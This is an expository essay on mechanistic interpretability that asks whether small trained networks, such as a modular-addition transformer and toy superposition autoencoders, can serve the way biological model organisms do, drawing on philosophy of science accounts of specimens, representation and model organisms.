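# Small trained networks as concrete instances, compared with biological model organisms

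## Small trained networks and biological model organisms

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Much of its most complete work concerns very small networks, often trained on a single task in arithmetic or logic, but people most want to understand large language models, which have up to a trillion adjustable numbers. Researchers who study small networks sometimes defend the practice by comparing it to genetics, where studies of fruit flies, worms and mice revealed a great deal about animals in general, including humans. The comparison rests on the fact that a small trained network is a neural network, just as a fly is an animal. How far this fact supports conclusions about large models is a question for the philosophy of science, and most of the philosophers who have worked on it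 were writing about organisms.

### Networks and what training does to them

A neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple steps. Each layer multiplies its input numbers by other numbers, called weights or parameters, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule to each sum. A common rule replaces negative sums with zero. The results then go to the next layer, which repeats the process. The units that hold the sums are called neurons because they loosely resemble brain cells. The weights determine what the network does, so two networks with the same wiring but different weights can behave entirely differently.

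Nobody writes the weights by hand. A training run starts from random ones. The computer feeds in examples, measures with a single number (the loss) how wrong the outputs are, works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and nudges each weight in the direction that lowers it. For one weight $w$ the update is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

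where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. This is gradient descent, and a training run repeats it thousands or millions of times. So the engineers choose the wiring, the data and the loss, but the procedure that the finished network carries out emerges from the run, and there is no design document in which to look it up.

Language models are networks trained to predict the next piece of a text. They chain together many simple operations on strings of numbers that represent words, as Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025) explains. Most of them are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. An attention layer lets each position in the text draw information from other positions, in proportions that depend on what those positions contain. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each position separately. Large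 transformers stack dozens of these pairs of layers, while a "one-layer" transformer has a single pair.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for the procedure that a network has learned in training. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines the field as the attempt to explain a network's behaviour by uncovering the causal mechanisms behind it, where a mechanism is a set of parts and activities organised to produce the behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey and colleagues, 2025) gives the field much the same aim. A record of inputs and outputs is not enough to identify the mechanism, because many different procedures can produce the same outputs. Unlike such a record, an account of the mechanism lets researchers predict the effects of interventions, such as which ability the network should lose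 when a particular part is deleted.

### An adding network and a language model

The standard example of success is a network that does clock arithmetic. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add whole numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. They trained it on about 3,800 of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible questions, or 30 per cent, for 40,000 passes through the data. The network soon got every training question right but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100 per cent, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking.

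The jump suggests that the network had stopped relying on a memorised table, and Nanda and colleagues worked out what it did instead. The first layer of weights places each number $a$ on a circle, at the angle $2\pi k a/113$ for some whole number $k$. Adding two angles then adds the two numbers, and a full turn of the circle takes care of the wrapping round. The attention and MLP layers perform this addition by way of the school formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. Every candidate answer $c$ receives a score proportional to

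$$\cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

which is highest when $c$ is the correct answer. On one circle alone the best wrong candidate would score 0.998 to the right one's 1, which is too close for comfort. The network therefore uses five circles at once, with $k$ equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and adds the scores. Wrong answers that come close on one circle do badly on another.

The evidence for this account is unusually good. Five cosine terms of the predicted form explain 95 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. Removing the five key frequencies from the network's computation reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95 per cent of frequencies improved it slightly. The researchers also found broadly consistent results in networks with more layers and with prime numbers other than 113. It helps a great deal that the task is finite, because they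 could run the network on every possible question.

Nanda and colleagues' adding network has about 227,000 parameters, calculated from the dimensions they report. Researchers still regularly use networks of this type. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) reports about 220,000 parameters in a near-identical network that adds modulo 97. By comparison, Mistral Large 4, a large present-day network from the French company Mistral, has one trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, according to Franzen (2026) in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Franzen also reports that Mistral trained it for roughly two months on 4,000 specialised processors, with text in more than 160 languages. It has about 4.4 million times as many parameters as Nanda and colleagues' network.

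Anyone with enough hardware can inspect every number in Mistral's Large 4 model, because Mistral put the weights online in October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). The difficulty is knowing what to look for. In the adding network, most neurons follow a single frequency, which gives the investigator an obvious place to start. Williams and colleagues note that in larger networks the visible parts often don't match any one function, and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated properties of the input. Researchers also can't list every text a language model might receive, so they can't check every input as they can with the adding network's 12,769 sums.

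### Flies, worms, mice and an official list

Biologists have long worked on organisms that are convenient to study. In the early 1900s Thomas Morgan chose the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. The review *From few to many* lists its attractions as a rapid life cycle, easy upkeep and giant chromosomes, and describes the fly as central to the theory that chromosomes carry inheritance. Geneticists could breed many flies, cross unusual ones with normal ones and count how often a trait appeared in each generation. Biologists can trace the descent of every cell in the body of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, and the worm became crucial to the study of programmed cell death. Researchers identified the basic regulators of cell division in budding yeast, a single-celled fungus, and those findings informed the study of cancer. Mice and rats, as mammals, are more similar to humans. The Wistar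 Institute in Philadelphia standardised a strain of rat in 1906, which reduced variation between animals and made results easier to reproduce.

These animals did not begin as stand-ins for anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) describes most of the early work as research into basic biological processes, and fly researchers at first compared *D. melanogaster* with its close relatives. Only from the 1950s, with the arrival of molecular biology, did the fly come to serve as a guide to other species. (The rat got there sooner; physicians were already using it to study human disease in the nineteenth century.)

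The phrase "model organism" is younger still. Biologists used it occasionally before the 1990s, and it spread with the Human Genome Project, whose 1990 report featured five species alongside the human: a gut bacterium, budding yeast, the fruit fly, the roundworm and the mouse. Genome projects were expensive and many organisms had advocates, so in February 1999 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency for medical research, convened a meeting to help set priorities among them, recorded in *Non-Mammalian Models Workshop* (1999). In 2000 the agency published an official list of eight: mouse, rat, fruit fly, zebrafish, frog, roundworm, social amoeba and budding yeast. It added thale cress, a small weed, the following year, and the chicken, the water flea, a mould and a second yeast by 2007. An archived copy of NIH's *Model Organisms for Biomedical Research* from January 2009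 shows all thirteen, which do not include the gut bacterium despite its importance to genetics.

A place on the list brought prestige and funding. An internal NIH study found that projects on model organisms won grants at a higher rate than applications overall, and biologists hurried to propose the species they favoured. It is less clear whether the listed species then crowded out others. *A Pragmatist-Artifactualist view of experimental model organisms* reports that their share of experimental articles rose from about half in the 1960s and 1970s to three quarters from 1990 onwards. That figure seems to come from a single journal, *Genetics*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites a survey of some 817,000 publications in which the share fell from 26–28 per cent in the 1980s to 21–22 per cent in the 2010s. The list was drawn up partly to direct funding, so a species' presence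 on it does not establish that what happens in that species also happens in people.

Philosophers have since tried to define "model organism". In the most influential account, Rachel Ankeny and Sabina Leonelli reserve the term for species that have a research community organised around them and from which biologists extrapolate results to a wide range of other species and phenomena. By that standard, most laboratory organisms are only experimental organisms.

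### Two things called a model

The word "model" has different meanings in machine learning and the rest of science, which can cause confusion here. To an engineer, a model is a trained network, such as Mistral Large 4 or the adding network. To most other scientists, a model is a stand-in, such as a set of equations for the weather or a mouse with a human disease, that they study or manipulate to learn about something else. A "small model" could therefore be a small network or a simplified substitute for a large one, and people can switch between these meanings in an argument without anyone noticing. Every small trained network is a model in the engineer's sense, but it is a stand-in only when somebody uses it to draw conclusions about another system, called the target.

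"Network" is the safer word for the trained object because it doesn't imply that the object stands in for something else. An equation that describes how the loss falls during training is a stand-in but not a network. A small transformer is always a network, but it is a stand-in only when it is studied to learn about large ones, which is the interesting case.

A similar confusion can arise in a related debate, about whether neural networks used as substitutes for animals or people should count as model organisms. Some psychologists and neuroscientists use networks this way, giving an artificial agent tests of navigation or object permanence that were designed for living creatures. Hardalupas (2021), discussed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, doubts that such networks are model organisms, because deep networks give no principled basis for projecting results onto any definite class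 of organisms. This doubt concerns inferences from networks to brains. When the target is another network, the investigator can at least name an obvious class, but still has to show that results carry across it.

### The claim

People who present results on small networks are regularly asked for proof that the results apply to large language models. One reply follows the example of Judah Folkman, the surgeon who pioneered the treatment of cancer by cutting off a tumour's blood supply. In the 1990s, after two of his drugs had cured tumours in laboratory mice, a reporter asked him what the result meant. Folkman answered that he could probably cure a cancer patient who happened to be a mouse. He claimed only what the evidence showed, but people still understood the experiment to be relevant beyond mice. Drugs based on his idea now treat cancer in people, though many other treatments that work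 in mice have failed in humans.

Applied to networks, Folkman's sentence would mean that researchers can probably understand a network if it is small and computes something like a logical formula. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) support this modest claim in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* with a theory of how networks compute Boolean expressions, which are formulas made of "and", "or" and "not". They add that the same coding scheme "potentially underlies other categories of neural network computation". Nanda and colleagues similarly present their adding network as a case study in emergence, the appearance of new abilities as networks grow or train for longer. Both groups study small networks to learn about networks more broadly.

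Defenders of studying small networks accept that some phenomena appear only in large ones, but argue that small networks show what a finished explanation looks like, and that researchers can then check which principles still hold at larger sizes. An essay in The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, makes a similar case. It describes how researchers used a network with a single hidden neuron to show that silencing one element at a time gives a false picture of how the whole network works. They devised a method for silencing combinations instead, and later applied it to a network of 56 billion parameters. This is a success for starting small, but it was the method that carried over, and a method can work on a large network even if nothing found inside the small one is true of it. The essay also mentions that deep visual networks seem to build up from edges to shapes to objects, which the smallest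 networks could not have revealed.

According to the biological comparison, a small trained network is a concrete member of the same class as large networks, and not just good practice, because gradient descent produced the weights of both. On this view, reasoning from small networks to large ones is like reasoning from flies to mammals, and unlike reasoning from an equation to the world. A set of equations resembles its subject only in the respects that its author built in, whereas a small network, like a fly, has features that nobody put there on purpose, such as the five circles.

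The interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra draws a different lesson from biology. In a 2025 interview with Quanta Magazine, she adapted a remark about evolution by the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky: "Nothing makes sense in AI except in the light of stochastic gradient descent." She was describing how to explain any network, large or small. Her remark leaves open whether a shared training procedure supports generalizing from one network to another, as shared ancestry does for animals.

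A one-layer transformer and Mistral Large 4 are both neural networks, while a set of equations is not. But flies and whales are both animals, and much of what is true of flies is false of whales. Suppose someone has traced, step by step, how a transformer with 227,000 parameters adds numbers modulo 113. What can they conclude about a network with a trillion parameters, and would that conclusion be any weaker if they had studied a set of equations instead?

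## Concrete instance or representation

Biologists call both fruit flies and sets of equations "models", and philosophers disagree about whether the two play the same role in research. *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models* (Levy and Currie, 2015) argues that they don't. A scientist who reasons from a fly to a rabbit relies on a different kind of evidence from one who reasons from an equation to a fishery. The paper does not discuss neural networks, so applying its distinction to them means extending it.

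### Volterra's fish and Morgan's flies

Their example of a theoretical model comes from the Adriatic Sea. Fishing there almost stopped during the First World War, and the marine biologist Umberto D'Ancona found that predatory fish made up a larger share of the population afterwards than before. His father-in-law, the mathematician Vito Volterra, tried to explain this with two equations, one for the number of prey $V$ and one for the number of predators $P$:

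$$\frac{dV}{dt} = rV - aVP \qquad\qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = b\,aVP - mP$$

Prey multiply at the rate $r$, and predators catch them at the rate $aVP$, which depends on how often the two meet. Multiplying the catch by $b$ gives the number of new predators, and predators die at the rate $m$.

Volterra made assumptions that hold in no real sea: that the fish mix at random, that prey would multiply forever if nothing ate them, and that predators hunt only one kind of prey. But he kept a feature he knew real fisheries had, which is that more predators slow the growth of the prey and more prey speed up the growth of the predators. In the equations, the two populations rise and fall in turn. Over a full cycle, the average number of prey is $m/ab$ and the average number of predators is $r/a$. Fishing removes both kinds in proportion to their numbers, which has the same effect as lowering $r$ and raising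 $m$. It therefore leaves more prey and fewer predators on average, and a halt in fishing does the opposite, as D'Ancona had observed. (Levy and Currie's text reverses the effect of fishing at one point.) Volterra concluded that his equations explained the change in the Adriatic, because the real fishery shared the feature that produced the result.

Thomas Morgan's group, by contrast, first collected its fruit flies from window sills and backyards, and only later bred standard strains. The group treated its findings about heredity as true of moths, pigeons, cats, silkworms, rabbits and several plants. The fly was one of the sexually reproducing organisms that Morgan wanted to learn about. Nobody had designed it to resemble the others, and Morgan had no list of shared features to check. Levy and Currie call an organism used in this way a specimen, and they describe the step from fly to pigeon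 as an extrapolation from one member of a class to the others.

Membership of the class does not justify that step by itself, as Levy and Currie point out. The biologist also needs a reason to think that the class is uniform in the relevant respect, such as known similarities across it or common descent. (The biologist could also look directly at the pigeon, but then the fly has only suggested where to look.)

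To trust Volterra, one has to check whether the Adriatic has the features he wrote into his equations, whereas to trust Morgan, one has to check whether sexually reproducing organisms differ much from flies in how they pass on their chromosomes. An equation whose assumptions roughly hold can support a firmer conclusion than a fly from a class that might vary in many ways, so specimens aren't better guides in general. If small networks are like flies, people who generalize from them need evidence that other networks don't differ much in the respect being studied, and the comparison with flies doesn't supply that evidence.

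Levy and Currie add that a theorist chooses the parts of a model, or specifies them to match a target, and so knows them better than anyone knows the parts of a fly. What the researcher stipulated and what came out of training vary a good deal across the neural networks that researchers study.

### From a training run to an equation

The adding network is the closest to a fly. Nanda and colleagues chose the task, the number 113, the single layer, its 512 MLP neurons and its four attention heads, which are attention steps that run side by side. They also chose the share of sums to train on and the strength of weight decay, a penalty that keeps pulling the weights towards zero. Some of these choices affected the result. For example, the delayed jump in accuracy did not happen without a penalty of this kind. But the circles and their five frequencies came from training. Six frequencies stand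 out in the first layer of weights, though the later parts of the network make significant use of only five. An engineer writing the weights by hand would have had no reason to include the sixth. The network is therefore a specimen for questions about what gradient descent produces in small transformers.

The second case is harder to classify. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, wanted to know why single neurons in large networks often respond to several unrelated things. They suspected that networks represent more features than they have dimensions to put them in, which they call superposition. A feature here is a property of the input, such as a floppy ear in a picture or a mention of a particular famous person in a text. To see whether superposition could happen at all, they trained a very small network to squeeze a list of $n$ numbers, $x$, into a shorter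 list of $m$ numbers, $Wx$, and then to restore the original:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top} W x + b)$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $W^{\top}$ is the table of weights $W$ with its rows and columns swapped, and $b$ is a list of adjustable offsets. Autoencoders are networks that learn to reconstruct their input.

The inputs came from a random number generator. Each $x_i$ stands for one feature. It is zero with probability $S$, and otherwise falls anywhere between 0 and 1 with equal chance, a choice that Elhage and colleagues describe as arbitrary. The loss is the squared error, with each feature weighted by an importance $I_i$ that the researchers set:

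$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i \,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

This set-up contains three assumptions about real networks: most features are absent from most inputs, there are more features than neurons, and some features matter more than others.

Training then found $W$ and $b$. One network had 20 features and 5 dimensions. When every feature was always present, training gave one dimension to each of the five most important features and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the network represented more of them, at first in pairs pointing in opposite directions. In another run, with five features in two dimensions and each feature absent 90 per cent of the time, the five directions formed a pentagon.

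The smallest case shows why rarity matters. Take two equally important features, a single dimension and offsets of zero, and let each feature be present with probability $p$. If the network stores only the first feature, it always misses the second, and the average loss works out at $p/3$. If it stores them in opposite directions, with $W = [1, -1]$, it restores both perfectly unless they occur together, and the average loss is $p^2/3$. With $p = 0.1$ the losses are about 0.033 and 0.003, so sharing the dimension is ten times better. (If the network may also guess a constant for the feature it drops, the gap narrows, and when features are common this particular way of sharing loses.)

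Elhage and colleagues did this type of calculation for a range of rarities and importances, then compared the results with ten trained networks at each setting. Both the calculations and the networks showed a sudden switch between dropping the extra feature and sharing a dimension. Elhage and colleagues call the calculation a "toy model of the toy model". In Levy and Currie's terms, it is a theoretical model whose target is a small network.

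The autoencoder is a neural network and also serves as a theoretical model of language models. Gradient descent produced superposition in it, which is enough to show that superposition can happen in a neural network. The argument that it also happens in language models depends on the three assumptions. Someone has to ask whether the features of real text are rare, numerous and of unequal importance, just as Volterra had to ask whether real fish populations affected each other as his equations required. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and they thought there was a good chance that the neat geometry was partly peculiar to their set-up.

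Later researchers have treated the set-up as something to adjust. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) uses the same network but makes all features equally important. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) asks when a choice of $W$ and $b$ can restore rare features well. One could answer that question without training anything, so the autoencoder here is about as much a mathematical object as Volterra's equations are.

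The third case involves no training. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a human-written program into the weights of a transformer. The programs are in RASP, a language whose operations roughly match the parts of a transformer. The compiler turns operations on single positions into MLP layers, and operations that move information between positions into attention layers. It also gives every variable its own separate dimensions. One program computes, at each position in a string of letters, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". The compiled network has 14 dimensions, 12 of which encode the input. It has four layers, two of which do nothing and are there only because a transformer has to alternate between attention and MLP layers.

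A compiled transformer runs like any other transformer, but a person specified its entire computation. Lindner and colleagues say only that such weights "could, in principle, be learned". They don't treat a compiled transformer as evidence of what training usually produces, and doing so would be a mistake. Its main use is to test interpretability tools. Researchers know the right answer in advance, so they can check whether a tool recovers it. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses the Elhage autoencoder for the same purpose, because the mechanisms that a good method should find in it are also known. Using a network this way is more like checking scales with a known weight than like studying a model organism, such as a fly, or an equation.

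A compiled transformer and a large language model are both transformers, but only the large language model was trained by gradient descent. The compiled transformer is therefore as good an instance as any other for claims about what transformers can compute, but it is not an instance for claims about what they tend to learn.

Some networks combine features of compiled and trained ones. Lindner and colleagues froze the weights of compiled networks and trained one extra matrix to compress their representations into fewer dimensions. The trained part dropped unnecessary features and put less important ones in superposition, much as in the autoencoder. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) describes translating compiled transformers into ones whose weights are distributed like those of trained networks. Friedman and colleagues worked in the opposite direction.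 According to *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024), they trained transformers under such tight constraints that one can read the finished network back as a program. Gradient descent produces this program, but only in a language that the researchers chose.

The last case is an equation. Theorists often study what happens to a network as its layers become infinitely wide, because the mathematics gets simpler. Under one standard way of scaling the weights, with very small training steps and squared error as the loss, the outputs $f$ on the training examples obey

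$$\frac{df}{dt} = -K\,(f - y), \qquad\text{so that}\qquad f(t) = y + e^{-Kt}\,\bigl(f(0) - y\bigr)$$

where $y$ is the list of correct answers. $K$ is a table of numbers recording how much a training step on one example changes the output on another. In the infinite limit $K$ stays the same throughout training, which is why the equation has such a simple solution.

Here the theorist stipulates everything and does algebra instead of training a network. Nobody can build an infinitely wide network, so there is no specimen to collect or dissect. To apply the equation to a real network, one has to check that the network meets its conditions, especially that $K$ barely changes. The adding network doesn't meet them, because its internal picture of the numbers went from random to a set of circles. Keeping $K$ fixed is also the theorist's choice, since under other ways of scaling the weights even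 an infinitely wide network changes its internal picture. Equations may still explain things about specimens that dissection can't. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that interpretability researchers have mostly described the mechanisms trained networks learn, and suggests that a mathematical theory of training could explain why those mechanisms form.

### Beetles, yeast and sudden jumps

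Levy and Currie distinguish specimens from theoretical models by how a scientist justifies an inference, and a scientist can use a living organism as a theoretical model. Their distinction therefore rules out classifying every trained network as a specimen and every equation as a theoretical model.

Experimental evolution provides two examples. In 1977 Michael Wade bred populations of flour beetles under different rules of selection, some of which favoured successful groups and others successful individuals. In 2012 William Ratcliff and colleagues put yeast, which normally lives as single cells, under conditions that favoured larger size, and it evolved into clumps of many cells. Wade wanted to learn about group selection and Ratcliff about the origin of many-celled life, and neither was especially interested in the species he used. Their populations stood in for others that are much harder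 to study, including some in the distant past.

Critics' responses show which kind of inference Ratcliff was making. Some biologists have argued that peculiarities of yeast affected his result. If he had used yeast as a specimen of the fungi, this would have been a reason to limit the conclusion to yeast and its close relatives. But he used it to represent a general process, so the criticism counts against the experiment's theoretical importance, as Levy and Currie note.

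People use the adding network in both ways. It is a specimen when they study how small transformers come to do modular arithmetic, but it is more like Ratcliff's yeast when they use it to explain why abilities appear suddenly in much larger networks. The adding network's ability jumped after thousands of passes through the same small set of sums, and the jump depended on weight decay. Anyone who uses it to explain a sudden jump in a language model should therefore say which of those conditions the language model shares, because it is not enough that both are transformers.

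Levy and Currie allow that experiments on real organisms may have an advantage over mathematics, even when the organisms serve as theoretical models, because the experiments can show that a process can happen. Experiments on trained networks seem to have the same advantage. Superposition was already a plausible hypothesis with some mathematics behind it when Elhage and colleagues trained an autoencoder that exhibited it, and anyone can train the same kind of network to see it for themselves.

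### Philosophers who reject the distinction

According to Levy and Currie, Michael Weisberg thinks a fruit fly is a theoretical model that differs from other concrete models, such as an engineer's scale model of a bridge, only in that nobody built it. On this view, the adding network would be a concrete model and Volterra's equations a mathematical one. Someone reasoning from either model to a language model would have to say how it resembles the language model.

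It is less clear which side of Weisberg's one remaining difference a trained network falls on. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states that "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown", and compares the study of them to natural science. That is right about the weights, but a one-layer transformer exists because a researcher decided to make it, and the researcher also chose what to train it on. In the autoencoder's case, a researcher even invented the training data.

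Sartori (2023) argues in *Model Organisms as Scientific Representations* that being a specimen is one way of being a representation. A patch of turquoise cloth in a draper's window is itself turquoise cloth, but it also represents the cloth inside the shop, because the draper put it there to show the colour. He thinks a laboratory fly similarly represents other animals because biologists use it to form hypotheses about them.

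Sartori also thinks the differences Levy and Currie describe are matters of degree. Laboratory animals are partly artificial, after generations of breeding and genetic engineering. Many theoretical models are hard to understand even for the people who made them. Physicists took 200 years to notice that Newton's mechanics allows random behaviour, and large climate models are hard for anyone to follow. When Volterra compared his equations with the sea, he needed background knowledge about ecology to decide which similarities mattered.

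Trained networks support Sartori on transparency. Levy and Currie connect being constructed with being well understood, but Nanda and colleagues chose the design of their network, could read every one of its weights, and still had to investigate what it was doing as they would a natural organism. Sartori is less convincing about background knowledge. Volterra needed it to judge whether the fishery had a feature he had already named, whereas Morgan needed to know whether animals might differ in ways he had not thought of. Both kinds of inference rest on assumptions, but the assumptions can go wrong in different ways, and even a difference of degree can be large enough to matter.

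The most useful part of Sartori's account may be what he calls a key, a rule for translating findings in the organism into claims about the target. A map's key converts centimetres into kilometres. The translation can be less direct in biology. Flies and vertebrates both fold their chromosomes into separate regions, but the protein mainly responsible for this in vertebrates appears at only 28 per cent of the boundaries in flies, where other proteins are probably more important. A biologist reasoning from flies to humans about this folding therefore has to match proteins by function. Sartori argues that one can't ask whether a claim about the target is true until one has used the key to work out what the claim is.

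Research on small networks often leaves the key unstated. Someone who says that the adding network shows how language models do arithmetic might mean that language models use the same five frequencies, which is implausible because those frequencies belong to one network adding modulo 113. They might instead mean that language models place numbers on some kind of circle, or only that gradient descent tends to find compact procedures where memorizing would also work. These claims need different evidence, and a result that refutes one may not refute the others. Researchers should therefore say which claim they mean, whether or not they agree with Sartori about representation.

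Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda (2025), in *Representing with model organisms*, try to settle the dispute by separating the organism from the model. They think an organism can carry a model but is never one itself. Their standard illustration is the Phillips-Newlyn machine of the 1950s, in which water flowing through pipes and tanks represented money moving around an economy. The machine needed a pump to work, but the pump didn't stand for anything. The model consisted only of the parts that someone had interpreted, such as the water and the tanks.

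Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda say the same of plants. Biologists studying thale cress and snapdragons developed a model of how flowers form, in which three kinds of gene activity, A, B and C, determine what grows in each ring of the flower. A alone gives sepals, A with B gives petals, B with C gives stamens, and C alone gives carpels, which hold the seeds. The model does not cover the roots, or almost anything else about the plant. They compare the organism to a territory and the model to a map of part of it, which biologists use to find their way around other territories.

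This fits the adding network surprisingly well. The network is the territory, and the formula that Nanda and colleagues extracted from it is the map. The two differ measurably. When the researchers used the formula in place of the network's output scores, the loss on sums outside the training set fell from $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ to $4.7 \times 10^{-8}$, so the formula performs better than the network it describes. When people say that the adding network taught them something about other networks, they are usually applying the formula, or a looser version of it, to those networks.

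The autoencoder is closer to the Phillips-Newlyn machine, in which water stands for money. In the adding network, the input 57 means 57, but in the autoencoder a random number between 0 and 1 stands for something like a mention of Martin Luther King. Without that interpretation, the experiment shows only that a small network can compress random numbers of a certain kind. The interpretation makes it a model of how language models store knowledge, and might be wrong even if every measurement is right.

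On this view, a process in the small network only has to resemble a process in the large one, and the networks don't have to be alike as wholes. The fact that Mistral Large 4 has millions of times as many parameters is therefore not an objection by itself. But biologists have grounds for expecting a resemblance before they look for it. Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda do not fully explain how inferences from one case to another are justified, but they agree with Levy and Currie that common descent is crucial when biologists choose which organism to study. Thale cress and snapdragons both inherited their flowers from a common ancestor that had them, whereas the adding network and Mistral Large 4 have no common ancestor.

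## Ankeny and Leonelli's account applied to small networks

In *What's so special about model organisms?*, Ankeny and Leonelli (2011) distinguish two decisions that biologists have to make when they use a laboratory organism. The representational target is the phenomenon that researchers use the organism to study. The representational scope is how wide a group of organisms they project the results onto.

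Ankeny and Leonelli use the frog as an example. In the late 1600s Marcello Malpighi studied frogs' lungs, which are much simpler than mammals' lungs but look similar and have a comparable basic structure. His target was respiration and his scope was mammals. Either can change while the other stays the same. Other physiologists used frogs to study a different target, muscle action, and someone could also study respiration with only frogs as the scope. A scope can be as narrow as one species or as wide as all living things.

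A finding's scope is how widely researchers think it applies, and they can be wrong. Ankeny and Leonelli admit that the justification for that scope often lies outside the research project, which meanwhile relies on "a sort of promissory note".

Their paper is about organisms, but its two terms are also useful for networks. People have studied at least two phenomena in the adding network, the delayed jump in accuracy and the use of circles to add, and one may justify claims of wider scope than the other. Delayed jumps might happen in many kinds of network trained for a long time on little data, while circles seem more likely where the task is cyclic.

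### Why most laboratory organisms are not model organisms

Every experimental organism has a target and some scope, but according to Ankeny and Leonelli, a model organism must have both a wide scope and a wide target. Biologists use it to learn about a very large class of living things, sometimes all of them (its scope), and they want to understand the whole organism (its target). They study its genetics, development and physiology, and eventually its evolution and ecology, and try to fit the results together.

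Most laboratory organisms are used for narrower purposes. Dogs are useful for studying behaviour, though their large genomes and slow breeding make them awkward for genetics. The developmental biologist Scott Gilbert studies red-eared terrapins because they turn soft tissue into bone as they form their shells. He calls them a "horrible system" for anyone who wants research material on any given day. His results might apply only to turtles, which Ankeny and Leonelli consider perfectly acceptable for an experimental organism.

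Sydney Brenner, Robert Horvitz, John Sulston and others identified the genes that regulate programmed cell death in the roundworm, and biologists then found corresponding genes in humans. The worm was useful because researchers already knew a great deal about its development and could compare other species with it.

Ankeny and Leonelli distinguish preparing an organism as a resource from using it in a particular experiment. They use this distinction to answer the objection that no laboratory studies a whole worm. Each group can work on a few genes or cells if the community keeps adding to a shared body of knowledge about the whole animal.

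That requires standard strains, so that laboratories work on nearly the same animal. Biologists call the standard strain the "wild type", although they produce it by breeding or genetic manipulation and try to keep it from varying. They also expect to be able to start with an unusual animal and find the gene responsible, or start with a known gene and find out what it does. The NIH put the frog *Xenopus* on its list even though the frog takes nearly three years to produce a new generation, which practically rules out this kind of genetics. Ankeny and Leonelli say that the emphasis on genes comes from the history of biology and isn't required in principle.

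The community also needs places to keep its strains and findings. Stock centres send out worms and seeds, and databases such as FlyBase and WormBase collect results. Researchers who use them are expected to contribute material and data in return, which thale cress researchers call "share and survive". Worm researchers call themselves "worm people" and meet as a group. There are no "pigeon people" in this sense, because scientists who use pigeons tend to meet others in their discipline, such as researchers who study behaviour.

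Ankeny and Leonelli later called this arrangement a repertoire. It consists of the materials, skills, institutions and shared commitments that turn a short-term collaboration into a lasting research community. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists its parts, including long-term government funding, leaders who are good at organising, and rules that let laboratories exchange materials freely. Planarian flatworms and axolotls lack some of these features, so Ankeny and Leonelli don't count them as model organisms, although biologists use them widely.

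Ankeny and Leonelli treat being a model organism as a matter of degree. Even mice and rats fall short in some respects, because many of the laboratories that use them have commercial or clinical reasons not to share. The encyclopedia uses "model organism" more loosely. It calls any organism that researchers use as a model of something else a "minimal" model organism, and reserves "complex" for those that meet several further criteria. The adding network could easily count as an artificial counterpart of a minimal model organism, so applying the more demanding criteria is more informative.

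### The adding network, GPT-2 small and Pythia

Ankeny and Leonelli would probably object to applying their criteria to networks. In 2011 they called research on model organisms distinctively biological and questioned whether non-living things could have a development, an evolutionary history or a genetic make-up, even metaphorically. Interpretability researchers have borrowed the term "model organism" anyway, and Sharkey and colleagues discuss what would make a good one for their field. The criteria are still useful for comparing the networks that researchers share.

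GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, is a transformer with 12 layers and about 124 million parameters. That is roughly 550 times as many parameters as the adding network has, and one eight-thousandth as many as Mistral Large 4 has. GPT-2 small is small only compared with present-day language models, and researchers have traced some of its behaviours but are far from explaining the whole network.

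*Pythia*, by Biderman and colleagues, describes a family of language models of the same name that the research group EleutherAI released in 2023. The original suite has 16 networks, two at each of eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. EleutherAI trained one network of each size on a large public collection of text and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. Networks trained on the same version received the text in the same order, and EleutherAI saved 154 copies of each at different points in training.

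The adding network's scope, like the frog's, depends on who is using it, and may be small transformers or networks in general. GPT-2 small has a wider scope, because researchers generally study it to learn about transformer language models rather than about GPT-2 small itself. Pythia has a similarly wide scope, and researchers can use it to test part of that scope. If they find the same mechanism at all eight sizes, it persists across a 170-fold increase in parameters. But the networks have the same basic design and learned from nearly the same text, so this would be little evidence about networks with other designs or training data.

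None of the three has a whole organism's full range of targets. Nanda and colleagues explained nearly everything the adding network does, but it does only one thing. Ankeny and Leonelli have a similar reservation about *Mycoplasma genitalium*, a bacterium with a very small genome. Its compactness attracts researchers, but its simplicity limits its value for comparison with other organisms.

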